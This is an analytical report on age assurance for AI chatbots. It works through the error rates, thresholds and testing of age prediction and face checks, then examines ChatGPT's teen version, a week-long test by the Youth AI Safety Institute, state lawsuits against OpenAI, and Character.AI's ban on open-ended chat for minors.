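| Stage | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 88,000 | 45,000 |
| Try the face check | 17,600 | 36,000 |
| Pass the face check | 352 | 21,600 |
| Pass the document check | 0 | 12,960 |
| End up in the teen version | 87,648 | 10,440 |
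| End up in the adult version | 12,352 | 889,560 |

The model correctly classifies 95% of adults, but only 66% of the users it flags as minors are minors. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so the 5% of adults it misclassifies make up the other 34% of flagged users.

Of the 10,440 adults who stay restricted, 9,000 never appealed. A flawless document check would help only the other 1,440. A clearer notice might help more adults by prompting more of them to appeal. If 90% of flagged adults appealed instead of 80%, the number left restricted would fall to 6,120.

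The 60% pass rate for the face check may be too high, because a buffer stops most adults in their early twenties. If the rate were 30%, the number left restricted would rise only to 11,520, but the number of adults who would have to show a document would rise from 14,400 to 25,200.

### Why a stricter appeal misses the point

The appeal lets 352 minors through, while the model misses 12,000 who never need to appeal. A perfect face check would therefore cut the number of minors in the adult version by less than 3%. If a tenth of the minors who appealed tried to evade the check by borrowing an adult's face or passport, and half of those succeeded, about 880 more would get through, but the total would still be far smaller than the number the model misses.

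To reach the 12,000 minors, the operator has to act on accounts that the model did not flag. It could lower the model's threshold. Suppose the model then catches 94% of minors but flags 12% of adults. It would miss 6,000 fewer minors and flag 63,000 more adults, or about ten more adults for each additional minor caught.

A service can also put a check in front of its riskiest features. If 3,000 of the missed minors asked for sexual role-play, a face check at that point would let through about 60 of them.

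The operator could also check everyone by face. The next table keeps the same pass rates and assumes that all users take part.

| Design | Minors in the adult version | Adults asked for a document | Adults left restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, then appeal | 12,352 | 14,400 | 10,440 |
| The same with a lower threshold | 6,376 | 34,560 | 25,056 |
| Face check for everyone | 2,000 | 360,000 | 36,000 |

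Checking everyone keeps out far more minors than the first design, but it also means asking 25 times as many adults for a document. Assuming full participation is also optimistic. If a fifth of adults refused, as in the appeal, about 209,000 would go without the full version. A universal check also gives every minor a reason to cheat. If a tenth of the 100,000 minors used an adult's face or document and half of them succeeded, about 5,000 more would get in.

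The figure of 360,000 is probably too high for a mixed-age public in good lighting. In the August 2025 results from Hanaoka and colleagues, most products sent 8% to 14% of adults to another check at a threshold of 25. At 14%, 126,000 adults would be asked for a document. However, that calculation gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, and a chatbot's users may well be younger.

### Adding more checks

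Australia's 2025 Age Assurance Technology Trial examined such sequences of checks, and its *Part F* reports no substantial technological limits on them. Some suppliers began with a face estimate and fell back on documents, while others asked for stronger evidence when a user's behaviour contradicted an earlier result. But some did not make clear when the next check would start, which a buyer needs to know to work out figures like the ones above.

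Adding checks can help adults get in or keep minors out, depending on how the operator combines them. Suppose each check wrongly passes 2% of the minors who try it, and errors on different checks are independent. If users need to pass only one of three checks, an adult without a passport can prove their age another way, but a minor who tries all three has about a 6% chance of passing at least one. If users must pass two checks, a minor's chance falls to 0.04%, but an adult with a 90% chance of passing each has only an 81% chance of passing both.

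These calculations assume that the errors are independent, which they often are not. For example, an older brother can use his own face, passport and bank login to get a younger sibling through three different checks. Multiplying suppliers' error rates can therefore make a sequence look much safer than it is, so the operator should test the full sequence on one group of people.

### How the share of minors changes the result

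Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on three numbers:

precision = s × c / (s × c + (1 − s) × f)

Here s is the share of accounts that belong to minors, c is the share of minors the model catches, and f is the share of adults it flags. The table keeps c at 88% and f at 5%.

| Accounts belonging to minors | Flags that are correct | Minors among unflagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
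| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 48% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 66% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 81% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 92% | 7.8% |

An assistant for accountants might resemble the top row, where the model flags 8,800 minors but also 49,500 adults. A companion app popular with teenagers might resemble the bottom row, where 92% of flags are correct, but about one in 13 of the users left in the adult version is a minor. If a supplier quoted the companion app's 92% precision to the accountants' service, the figure would be almost no help in estimating how many of that service's flags would be wrong.

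Few operators know their share of minors, because many users lie about their age. If a good test has established c and f, they can estimate it from the share of accounts that the model flags:

s = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

In the example, the model flags 13.3% of accounts, and the formula estimates that 10% belong to minors. This estimate is sensitive to f, the share of adults the model flags. If f is really 8% rather than 5%, the same 13.3% implies that only 6.6% of accounts belong to minors, so it is safer to plan for a range.

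### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

Let M be the harm of treating a minor as an adult, and A the harm of treating an adult as a minor. If p is the probability that an account belongs to a minor, the teen version does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A. This is the case when

p > A / (A + M)

If missing a minor is as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, the operator should restrict accounts that are more than 50% likely to belong to minors. If missing a minor is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10%, and if it is 49 times as bad, the cut-off is 2%. This rule works only if the model's scores are calibrated.

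A good appeal process reduces A and so justifies a stricter threshold. Suppose an operator counts a missed minor as 30 units of harm, a lasting restriction on an adult as 10, and the trouble of appealing as 1. With no appeal, the cut-off is 10/40, or 25%. With the appeal process in the worked example, 80% of flagged adults appeal and 23% stay restricted, so flagging an adult does about 3.1 units of harm on average, and the cut-off drops to 3.1/33.1, or about 9%.

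Test data can show what a threshold implies about M and A, although nobody can calculate either value from the data alone. For Idemia's second algorithm, raising the face threshold from 25 to 28 cut the share of 17-year-olds who passed from 1.9% to 0.7%, but raised the share of adults sent to another check from 14.0% to 19.4%. On a service with 900,000 adults and 100,000 minors, all of them 17, that means 1,200 fewer minors admitted and 48,600 more adults asked for a document. The change is worthwhile only if admitting a minor is at least 40 times as bad as asking an adult for a document. If 40% of users were 17, admitting a minor would need to be only about seven times as bad, so services using the same software may need different thresholds.

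It seems right to give errors that affect young adults full weight, since a discount would hide errors in the group with the fewest other ways to prove its age. Hanaoka and colleagues reject the argument that people who look young should expect extra checks, on the grounds that these checks are needed only because the software is imperfect.

Operators have a commercial reason to set M too low. Publishing the ratio of M to A would let a regulator or a parents' group challenge it.

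### When the age is unknown

An operator that knows nothing about a particular user can start from the share of minors among similar users. Suppose 10% of signed-out visitors are minors, and the operator considers a missed minor 20 times as bad as a flagged adult. The 10% share is above the resulting cut-off of 1/21, or just under 5%, so the teen version is the right default. If a missed minor is twice as bad, as might be true of a recipe assistant, the cut-off rises to 33%, so the adult version is reasonable.

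The relevant share of minors is the share in the group being checked, not in the service as a whole. Children who lose their accounts may keep using the service signed out, as many did in Australia, so signed-out visitors may include a higher share of minors than account holders do. The share may also be different among new accounts.

The same default should apply when the model returns a refusal or an error, and while a new account has too little history to judge.

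### What a test has to cover

Testing a model once is not enough. Every audio model that Stewart and colleagues tested sometimes placed the same recording both under 13 and over 18, which a single run per child would have missed. One model also gave yes-or-no answers that contradicted its own numerical estimates, which a test of the estimates alone would have missed. The researchers recommend evaluating the whole pipeline, which for a chatbot includes the prompt, the threshold, the rule for refusals and the appeal.

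The test needs participants whose ages the testers have confirmed from documents or school records. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification company, ran Australia's trial and describes its method in *Part B* (2025). About 1,250 to 1,300 people took part at 11 schools, in four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. A band of 16 to 17 is too wide for a chatbot with an age line of 18, because Idemia's second algorithm passed 17-year-olds more than twice as often as 16-year-olds.

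Testers should therefore recruit participants at each year of age from at least 13 to 24, and add older adults who are likely to be mistaken for minors, such as teachers and parents. They can then weight the results to match the service's users. To test an age threshold of 13, they also need to recruit younger children. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* says the trial's report acknowledged issues at that threshold.

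Tests of age prediction should use participants' real accounts, with a parent's consent for minors. Conversations from before participants joined the test are especially useful, because teenagers may write differently when they know someone is judging their age. None of the accounts should have been in the model's training data.

The testers should then follow old and new accounts for several weeks and record when the model flags each one, because a single catch rate doesn't show this delay. Suppose all 100,000 minors in the example opened accounts on the same day. The 12,000 whom the model never flags would spend a total of 4.4 million days in the adult version over a year. If the model took 50 days on average to flag the other 88,000, they would also spend a total of 4.4 million days there. The testers could report the share of minors flagged after one day, one week and one month.

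Tracking accounts over time also shows whether mistakes about adults add up. A model that flags a random 1% of adults as minors each month will have flagged about 11% of them by the end of the year, even though each monthly report shows an error rate of only 1%.

Evasion should be tested and reported separately, because tests with honest participants don't measure it. The Australian trial included at least 350 to 400 mystery-shopper cases across several suppliers, with disguises, altered inputs and adults pretending to be underage. A chatbot operator mostly needs to test minors trying to pass as adults. Children can attempt this under supervision, on a test service with nothing harmful behind the check. They should be able to try the ordinary tricks from the previous section, including getting help from an older relative, opening a new account and signing out.

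Finally, every adult whom the model flags during the test should go through the real appeal. The testers should record who gives up, at which step, and how long the others take. The operator's record of appeals is a poor substitute. In the worked example, 34,912 appeals succeed, which is 26% of all flags. An operator that counted only those as mistakes would underestimate the share of wrong flags, which is 34%, and would count 352 minors as adults.

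### How many people a test needs

If a face check stops all 300 of the 17-year-olds who try it, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. In general, a test that finds no errors among n people rules out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 people.

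If six of the 300 passed, the measured rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. Two products that scored 1% and 3% in tests of this size might be equally good.

A test's sample size is the number of people in it, not the number of messages or photographs. Forty chats from each of 300 teenagers are not 12,000 independent tests, because a teenager who writes like an adult in one chat will probably do so in others.

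Measuring accuracy separately for each group requires many more participants. Testing 300 people at each age from 13 to 17 takes 1,500 minors, and testing that many for every combination of two sexes and three skin-tone groups takes 9,000. If the groups are too small, chance can create an apparent difference between them or hide a real one. The Australian trial classed a difference of more than 4% between groups in one error rate as high bias. With 100 people in each of two groups and a true error rate of 5% in both, chance alone can easily produce a gap of that size.

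The trial aimed for at least 1,067 participants overall and 384 in each subgroup, which gives margins of error of three and five percentage points respectively for a result near 50%. The formula printed in the report would give four times as many people, but the totals are the standard ones for those margins. Samples of this size suit estimates of overall accuracy but are less suited to measuring rare errors at one age, because a margin of a few points can be larger than the error rate itself.

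### What a certificate shows

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Certification Scheme for Age Assurance Systems and Components* (2025) has four levels.

| Level | Minimum accuracy | Minimum number of people | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 30 | Low risk |
| Effective | 90% | 300 in one demographic group | Moderate risk |
| Highly Effective | 95% | 300 in each of at least three skin tones and both genders | High risk |
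| Strict | 99% | 3,000 across several groups and settings | Very high risk |

These levels are based on overall accuracy, which can hide errors on older teenagers. If 30 of the 3,000 people in a Strict test are 17, a system could treat all 30 as adults and still reach 99% accuracy if it made no other mistakes. The scheme requires test groups to vary in age and results to include error rates and age coverage, so a careful reader of the results could spot the problem, but someone who saw only the level could not.

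The scheme also permits smaller samples in some test designs, where the default minimum for Highly Effective is 400 people in total and 50 in each key group. If 17-year-olds were one such group, the test could find no errors among them and their true error rate could still be almost 6%.

Other parts of the scheme are stricter. One acceptance rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the measured accuracy, to reach the target. With 300 people and a target of 95%, this rule allows at most eight errors, whereas judging by measured accuracy alone would allow 15. Testers must also fix their measures and stopping rules in advance, so they can't keep testing until they get a good result.

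The level name "Highly Effective" resembles the phrase in British law, but Ofcom has set no minimum percentage, so the certificate does not by itself prove compliance. The third part of ISO/IEC 27566, which covers sampling, test methods and reporting, reached a 12-week ballot in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance standard builds out with new draft on analysis*.

### What a service should publish

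The certification scheme requires a public statement of how a system works and what it achieves, with a summary if the law restricts full publication. Its results table must include the version tested, the error rates with their margins, the sample and the limitations. A chatbot operator should publish all of that, along with figures that cover the rest of the process:

- the age line, the default for unknown ages and the order of the checks
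- missed minors at each age from 13 to 17, with the number of people tested
- flagged adults by age, with single years up to 24
- both error rates by sex, skin tone or ethnicity, disability and language
- the share of minors flagged after a day, a week and a month
- the number of appeals started, abandoned and granted, and the typical wait
- the success rate of each kind of evasion tested
- everyone excluded from the results, and why

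Excluding data from a test can improve the results without anyone noticing. The Australian trial left some images out of its skin-tone analysis because they were too poorly lit or too low in quality to classify. This is defensible if the aim is to compare results across skin tones, but real users also take selfies in bad light. An operator should count any image that its system cannot process as a failed check.

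The Age Assurance Technology Trial was fairly open. Its *Publications* page lists datasets for the test results and the mystery shoppers, and suppliers' individual test reports are public. However, the organisers published each report only after the supplier had agreed with how it represented the system and the findings. Suppliers should be able to correct factual errors, but requiring their agreement to the findings gives them too much influence. An operator that runs its own test should give the supplier a right of reply instead.

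The Free Speech Union, an Australian advocacy group, objects that the trial's method is not fully clear and that its organisers appointed the only peer reviewer. The review, in Part B, also concerns the plan for the trial and not its results. Publishing the data answers some of this criticism because outsiders can check the calculations, but they still cannot see how the testers handled cases that never entered the dataset.

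Operators have good reason to withhold details of how the system detects fake video, since these could help teenagers get around the checks, and the certification scheme requires only an outline of security protections. This concern is a weak reason to withhold error rates, because knowing that 2% of 17-year-olds pass a face check does not tell a 17-year-old how to pass it.

Published results also go out of date. The certification scheme requires suppliers to review their statements at least once a year and update them after a major change. A chatbot operator should repeat at least a small version of the test before a new model, prompt or threshold reaches users.

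## Age prediction in ChatGPT and other general assistants

ChatGPT is the world's most popular chatbot, with over a billion weekly users by September 2026. OpenAI sorts them into adults and minors by combining their stated age with a prediction. Outsiders have very few of the figures needed to judge this system. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, criticised OpenAI for publishing no safety data on individual features. Outsiders' knowledge of the system's errors comes from a newspaper report, complaints by adults and one week-long test.

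### From the first announcement to a teen version

On September 16, 2025, three weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's death, the company announced that it was building a system to tell adults from minors. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that the company's commitments to privacy, adults' freedom and teenagers' safety conflict. He argued that adults should be able to get flirtatious conversation or help with a story that depicts a suicide, but that teenagers should get neither, even for creative writing. OpenAI therefore had to tell the two groups apart, and Altman accepted that it might sometimes ask for identification, which he called a "privacy compromise for adults".

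OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". It described parental controls as the most reliable tool for families until the system was ready. Those controls work only when a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the Youth AI Safety Institute points out that the teenager can end the link at any time. The controls also don't cover a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult without telling anyone.

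OpenAI introduced age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026. It said the EU would follow "in the coming weeks." By November, its help page explained how users in Italy could exempt themselves from prediction by proving their age, so the system had reached at least part of the EU.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to separate adults from minors. It was preparing an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content, and its head of applications, Fidji Simo, expected to launch it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts*.

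ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18, 2026. Users enter it automatically if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). They do not need a new account, OpenAI's head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, said in an interview quoted in Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The company expected to finish the rollout within two weeks, except in Australia, where MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gave September 8 as the date for full availability. The teen version is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for some accounts, not a separate app or model.

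### What changes for a flagged account

The signals named at the January rollout were account age, hours of activity, patterns of use and stated age. By November, the OpenAI help page had added the "general topics" a user talks about. OpenAI does not say how much each signal counts, but the system can flag someone who gave an adult date of birth.

A flagged account stays open. At first, ChatGPT mainly reduced the user's exposure to content such as gore, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and sexual or violent role-play. Under the August version, the chatbot should also avoid romantic language and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. When a teenager seems to want an assignment done for them, it suggests a study mode that gives hints instead of answers. It also reminds users to take breaks, cautions them before some image uploads, and shows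 no advertisements.

These additions make both kinds of mistake more serious. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor may lose violent role-play when writing crime fiction, or get reminders about homework when taking an evening class. A minor the system misses goes without the new protections and may see advertisements, which can draw on the content of chats. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT treated stated ages of 13 and 17 alike, so confusing those two ages makes no practical difference. The teen version, as tested, therefore makes no distinction at age 16, which California will require for some settings from July 2027.

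When a new prediction moves an adult's account into the teen version, ChatGPT emails the user and prompts them to verify their age. Users can see their age category in the settings but cannot edit their date of birth there. Passing the selfie or document check described earlier restores the adult version and ends the predictions.

The help page offers the same check to people who object to having their age predicted, but says the option to verify does not appear for accounts already identified as adult. An adult whom the system has classified correctly therefore seems unable to stop prediction this way, and can only email OpenAI to object. Those who can use the check must give another company a selfie or a passport to stop the analysis, which many people will consider a poor exchange.

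### The reported 12% error rate

In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* both take the figure from the *Journal* report, so neither confirms it independently. The Decoder adds that the rate was about 12% "at times", which suggests it varied. Neither article explains how OpenAI measured the rate or at what threshold.

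The Decoder also reports about 100 million weekly users under 18. Multiplying that by the 12% gives 12 million missed minors, but this may be far off, because many minors state their real age and enter the teen version whatever the model predicts. If 22% of the minors claim to be adults, the minimum share Ofcom found for children's social media profiles, the model has to find 22 million minors. The 12% can then be interpreted in two ways.

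| What the 12% describes | Missed minors | Share of the 22 million that the model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on minors who claim to be adults | 2.6 million | 12% |
| Errors on all minors, including those who state their age | 12 million | 55% |

The model is a useful safeguard if the first reading is correct, but if the second is correct, it misses more than half of the teenagers it is meant to identify. OpenAI could settle which reading is correct by saying which accounts it tested.

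The share of adults wrongly flagged as minors is just as important, and OpenAI has not released it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that soon after the January rollout, adults complained that ChatGPT had put them in the teen version, and some did not want to give up more personal information to get out. These complaints show that the error occurs but not how often, since even a low error rate could produce many of them. If about 900 million of ChatGPT's weekly users are adults, wrongly flagging 0.1% of them would affect 900,000 people, and wrongly flagging 5% would affect 45 million.

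Press coverage linked the 12% error rate to the delay of adult mode. OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the feature in January, partly because they feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. On March 6 the company confirmed a second delay, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article. The Decoder described the postponement as indefinite, though OpenAI still said the feature was coming. The company said it wanted to focus on other products. The error rate may also have contributed to the delay, but these reports do not show that it did.

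How many minors adult mode would have admitted depends on whether all users had to verify their age first, and the reports differ on this. The Decoder warns that millions of teenagers could get access, which assumes that the feature would open for anyone the model had not flagged. The Fast Company article describes a feature for verified adults. If every user had to pass a selfie or document check first, a minor the model missed would still have to get through that check, and the 12% would matter much less.

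### When the system is unsure

OpenAI has repeatedly said that it errs on the side of caution when it cannot tell someone's age, but the way it describes that caution has changed.

| Date | What OpenAI said a user of uncertain age would get |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The under-18 version |
| January 2026 | "A safer experience" |
| June 2026 | "Our more protective experience" |
| October 2026 | Extra protections, weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens, while the system makes a prediction |

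The June wording comes from OpenAI's reply to a lawsuit by Florida, as quoted by the television station KEYT. The October wording comes from *Not safe for kids*, a report for Axios (Fried, 2026). OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, so a new account can spend that long in between the two versions. The November help page leaves out the two-week wait, the weaker protections, and what happens when the system is unsure.

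A middle setting seems reasonable. By the rough numbers above, about 2.4% of users who claim to be adults are minors (22 million out of 922 million). Starting everyone who claims to be an adult in the full teen version would reduce harm overall only if missing a minor were about 40 times as bad as restricting an adult. That ratio is plausible for sexual role-play, but less so for most other uses of a general assistant. OpenAI's original promise would have been hard to keep for new accounts, because nearly every new adult customer would have started in the teen version.

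Under the middle setting, a teenager who opens a new account every two weeks, each time with an adult birth date, might never receive a prediction. They would lose their saved chats, but someone who uses ChatGPT for homework may not care. Linking new accounts to old ones through a phone number or device would make this harder, but it would require more tracking. How much harm those two weeks do also depends on how strong the interim protections are, and OpenAI has not described them in detail.

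### A week as a 13-year-old on an adult account

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested what it takes to move an adult account into the teen version. Its testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camp, middle-school homework and needing permission or a ride from a parent. In some chats, they said outright that they were 13 and in middle school.

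ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts or ask the testers to verify their age, but it acknowledged in its replies that it was talking to a minor and sometimes correctly gave the user's age as 13. The Institute warns that parents who see such replies may assume that the teen protections are on.

According to Fried, OpenAI responded that the system deliberately requires several signals before it reaches a decision and may need up to two weeks. The test shows that someone who repeatedly says they are 13 can keep an adult account for at least a week, and OpenAI's explanation confirms that this can happen when the system works as designed. Because the test lasted only one week, it cannot show that the accounts would have stayed in the adult version indefinitely.

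The test has other limits. The testers were adults imitating children, and some of their behavior may have suggested that they were adults. For example, their accounts were active during school hours, when a real 13-year-old would usually be inactive. The accounts were also new, so the system had little history to use. Teenagers who use ChatGPT for months give it far more evidence, although they may never state their age as plainly as the testers did.

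The number of accounts also matters, and the Institute says only that there were several. If there were five, a system with a 45% chance of catching each one within a week would still miss all five about 5% of the time. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a system that catches nearly every such child within days, but it is consistent with one that catches a third of them. Even that may be too precise, because the testers used similar material on every account, so the accounts were not independent trials. The test also doesn't measure how often the system flags adults as minors, since nobody tested 19-year-olds writing as they normally would or parents asking about their children's homework.

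OpenAI also objected to the wider assessment, which covered more than 4,000 prompts and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. It mainly complained that much of the testing took place before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This may explain some missing alerts to parents, but it is irrelevant to the age-19 accounts, which did not depend on a link to a parent. ABC News also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which would ordinarily raise concern that its rating was too lenient.

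The Institute recommends treating every user as underage unless they have proved that they are an adult. For ChatGPT this would mean restricting or checking roughly 900 million people, and one week of evidence falls well short of justifying that. Its other proposals are easier to accept. OpenAI could say which accounts it runs age prediction on, how quickly the protections should start, and how a family can tell whether they are on. Anyone who knows where to look can already check the last of these by finding the age category in the settings. A simple next test would be to run the same accounts for a month.

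### Why the chatbot can know and the account stay the same

ChatGPT can write "since you're 13" to someone and continue to treat the account as an adult's, probably because OpenAI uses separate systems to write replies and predict age. The language model that writes the replies can read everything in the current chat, while the prediction system decides the account's age category from signals collected over time. Unless OpenAI passes the age inferred from the chat to the prediction system, a child can state their age in every chat without affecting the category. The help page's phrase "general topics" suggests that the prediction system may receive the information that a user talks about school but not that they wrote "I am 13", though OpenAI has not said so.

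The company has a good reason not to act on a single statement of age. "I'm 13" can appear in an adult's chats because the adult is joking, drafting dialogue or quoting a child, or because a child is using the adult's phone. Suppose that 30% of the 22 million minors who claim to be adults reveal their age in a chat, and that 1% of the 900 million adults have a similar statement in their chats. If one statement were enough to flag a user, ChatGPT would flag 6.6 million minors and 9 million adults, so most of the flags would be wrong.

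Suppose the system waits until it has seen such statements in three chats on different days. Perhaps 20% of the minors would meet that condition, but only 0.05% of the adults. The system would then flag 4.4 million minors and 450,000 adults, and about 91% of the flags would be correct. The percentages are invented, but requiring repetition would help similarly with other plausible numbers.

This supports OpenAI's decision to require several signals, but it does not explain the test result very well. The testers kept up the same story for a week, with details about school, puberty and parental permission that all suggested a minor. If the system counted those as separate signals, it had plenty. The remaining explanations are that it gives a lot of weight to the stated age of 19, that it waits for a minimum period whatever the user writes, or that it does not receive the relevant text.

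OpenAI could also protect the user before it has decided whether to treat the account as a teen's. When someone says they are 13, ChatGPT could apply the teen rules for the rest of that chat and ask whether the statement is true. This would take an adult novelist a few minutes and be much less of a burden than sending a selfie to Persona, so weaker evidence would justify it. The audit of five chatbots suggests that this is feasible, since written instructions alone were enough to make a commercial model act on a stated age. Role-play would be difficult to handle, because a user who has invented a 13-year-old character would trigger the rule repeatedly.

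An operator that leaves the two systems unconnected also takes a legal risk. Under laws that depend on actual knowledge, such as California's SB 243, a stored reply that repeats a user's age makes it harder for a company to claim it did not know. Courts would have to decide whether a model-generated reply counts as the company's own knowledge.

### What the states allege about age

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to NDTV's *Endangering Our Kids*, Florida alleges in its complaint that people can use ChatGPT for free with "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", and that paying customers give an age OpenAI cannot check. Florida also says OpenAI has taken no steps to keep preteens out. The state is seeking civil penalties and a court order to stop the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent,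 according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

In reply, OpenAI cited its age prediction, cautious default and parental controls. The age prediction system had been running since January, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had taken no steps. Florida's narrower point is stronger, because when the Youth AI Safety Institute opened free and paid accounts that summer, ChatGPT asked for an age each time but never for proof. The system also has no account to analyse when people do not sign in.

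Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that a harmful product was safe. The states cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a false appearance of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The same article reports their claim that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent or appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. A proposed class action, filed the day before in a California federal court for a mother and her two children, also concerns the collection of children's data.

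OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The courts have yet to test the states' allegations. The second claim will probably depend on what counts as an appropriate step. OpenAI can say that it does more than ask for a date of birth, which is all that many services have done. The states can reply that OpenAI's model apparently missed a substantial share of minors, and that the company knew.

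The charge of deception should concern other operators too, because it depends on what a company has said as well as what its system does. If a service promises to place minors in a protected version, anyone with a few test accounts can check whether it does. The service would be less exposed to the charge if it said that it identifies some minors, usually after a week or two.

### Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI

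Anthropic admits only adults to Claude and requires everyone to register. A teenager therefore cannot avoid its age analysis by signing out, as they can with ChatGPT, but they can open another account. Google's restrictions on Gemini for users under 18 do not apply to visitors who never sign in.

Auditors who tested five chatbots around the beginning of 2026 found that the public websites of Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity also answered them without a sign-in. An age prediction system that works on accounts, however accurate, cannot protect people who use a chatbot without signing in.

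## Under-18 restrictions on companion apps

Character.AI tried a teen version before it closed open-ended chat to minors. According to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, the company filtered the characters teenagers could use, limited romantic conversation, told users how long they had spent in the app and gave parents a tool for following their child's activity. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* reports that journalists using accounts with listed ages of 14, 16 and 17 could not open characters based on *The Hunger Games* or real celebrities.

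Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of such changes. Some of those teenagers presumably left, but others may have opened new accounts with an adult birth date, which would have reduced the number of declared minors without changing the number of minors actually using the service.

### From a two-hour limit to a ban

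Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that it would ban minors from open-ended chat by November 25, starting with a two-hour daily limit that would shrink until then (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Most teen versions of companion apps, by contrast, are built on the assumption that a conversation is safe once a filter has removed the harmful content.

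Minors kept their Character.AI accounts but could no longer chat with characters. They could still make videos, stories and streams with characters, and parents could still see reports on their activity, according to eSafety's *Character.AI*. Minors could also generate images and reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

### How the app decides who is under 18

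With the ban, Character.AI began using its own age prediction model alongside users' self-declared dates of birth. The model considers which characters a person chooses to talk to, their conversations, and any social media accounts they have linked, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company combines the model with outside tools such as Persona, which also handles ChatGPT's appeals. If a user's age is still unclear, the company asks for a selfie and then an identity document.

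A user's choice of character on a companion app is a new kind of age signal, with no close equivalent in general assistants. It is easy to misread, because many adults enjoy anime and school stories, and a teenager may prefer a middle-aged detective. A linked social media account may also contain a false birth date that its owner entered as a child.

Role-play makes it harder to estimate a user's age from conversation. A 30-year-old man who spends a month playing a pupil at a school for wizards mentions teachers, exams and curfews every evening. Waiting for more signals, as OpenAI does, doesn't help when the fiction is consistent, so the model has to distinguish the character's statements from the man's own.

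The selfie check is unlikely to clear many adults flagged as minors if the app's adult users are young, because a threshold several years above 18 rejects most 20-year-olds. Character.AI has not said what threshold it uses. A flagged 20-year-old who fails the selfie check cannot have open-ended conversations until they provide an identity document.

In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one adult companion user supported age limits but objected to OpenAI's plan to use Persona to verify ages, because it would attach names and birth dates to accounts. Another, who worked with teenagers, doubted that age checks would stop them.

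### What is known about the effect

Anand said the platform had about 20 million monthly users, less than 10% of whom described themselves as under 18. Up to two million people therefore stood to lose open-ended chat based on their stated age alone. It is unknown how many more the age model found. Character.AI has not published the number of accounts moved, adults wrongly restricted or minors missed, and nobody has published a test like the Youth AI Safety Institute's week-long test of ChatGPT.

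When the ban was announced, Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, told Bloomberg Government that the company's solution was "meaningless without transparency" about how it would check ages. The company has still not been transparent about the error rates of its age checks.

The little outside evidence is anecdotal. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use Character.AI, says that young people still get access, citing their many TikTok posts about the app. These posts are weak evidence of access after the ban, because they may show old conversations and the people posting them may be 18 or older.

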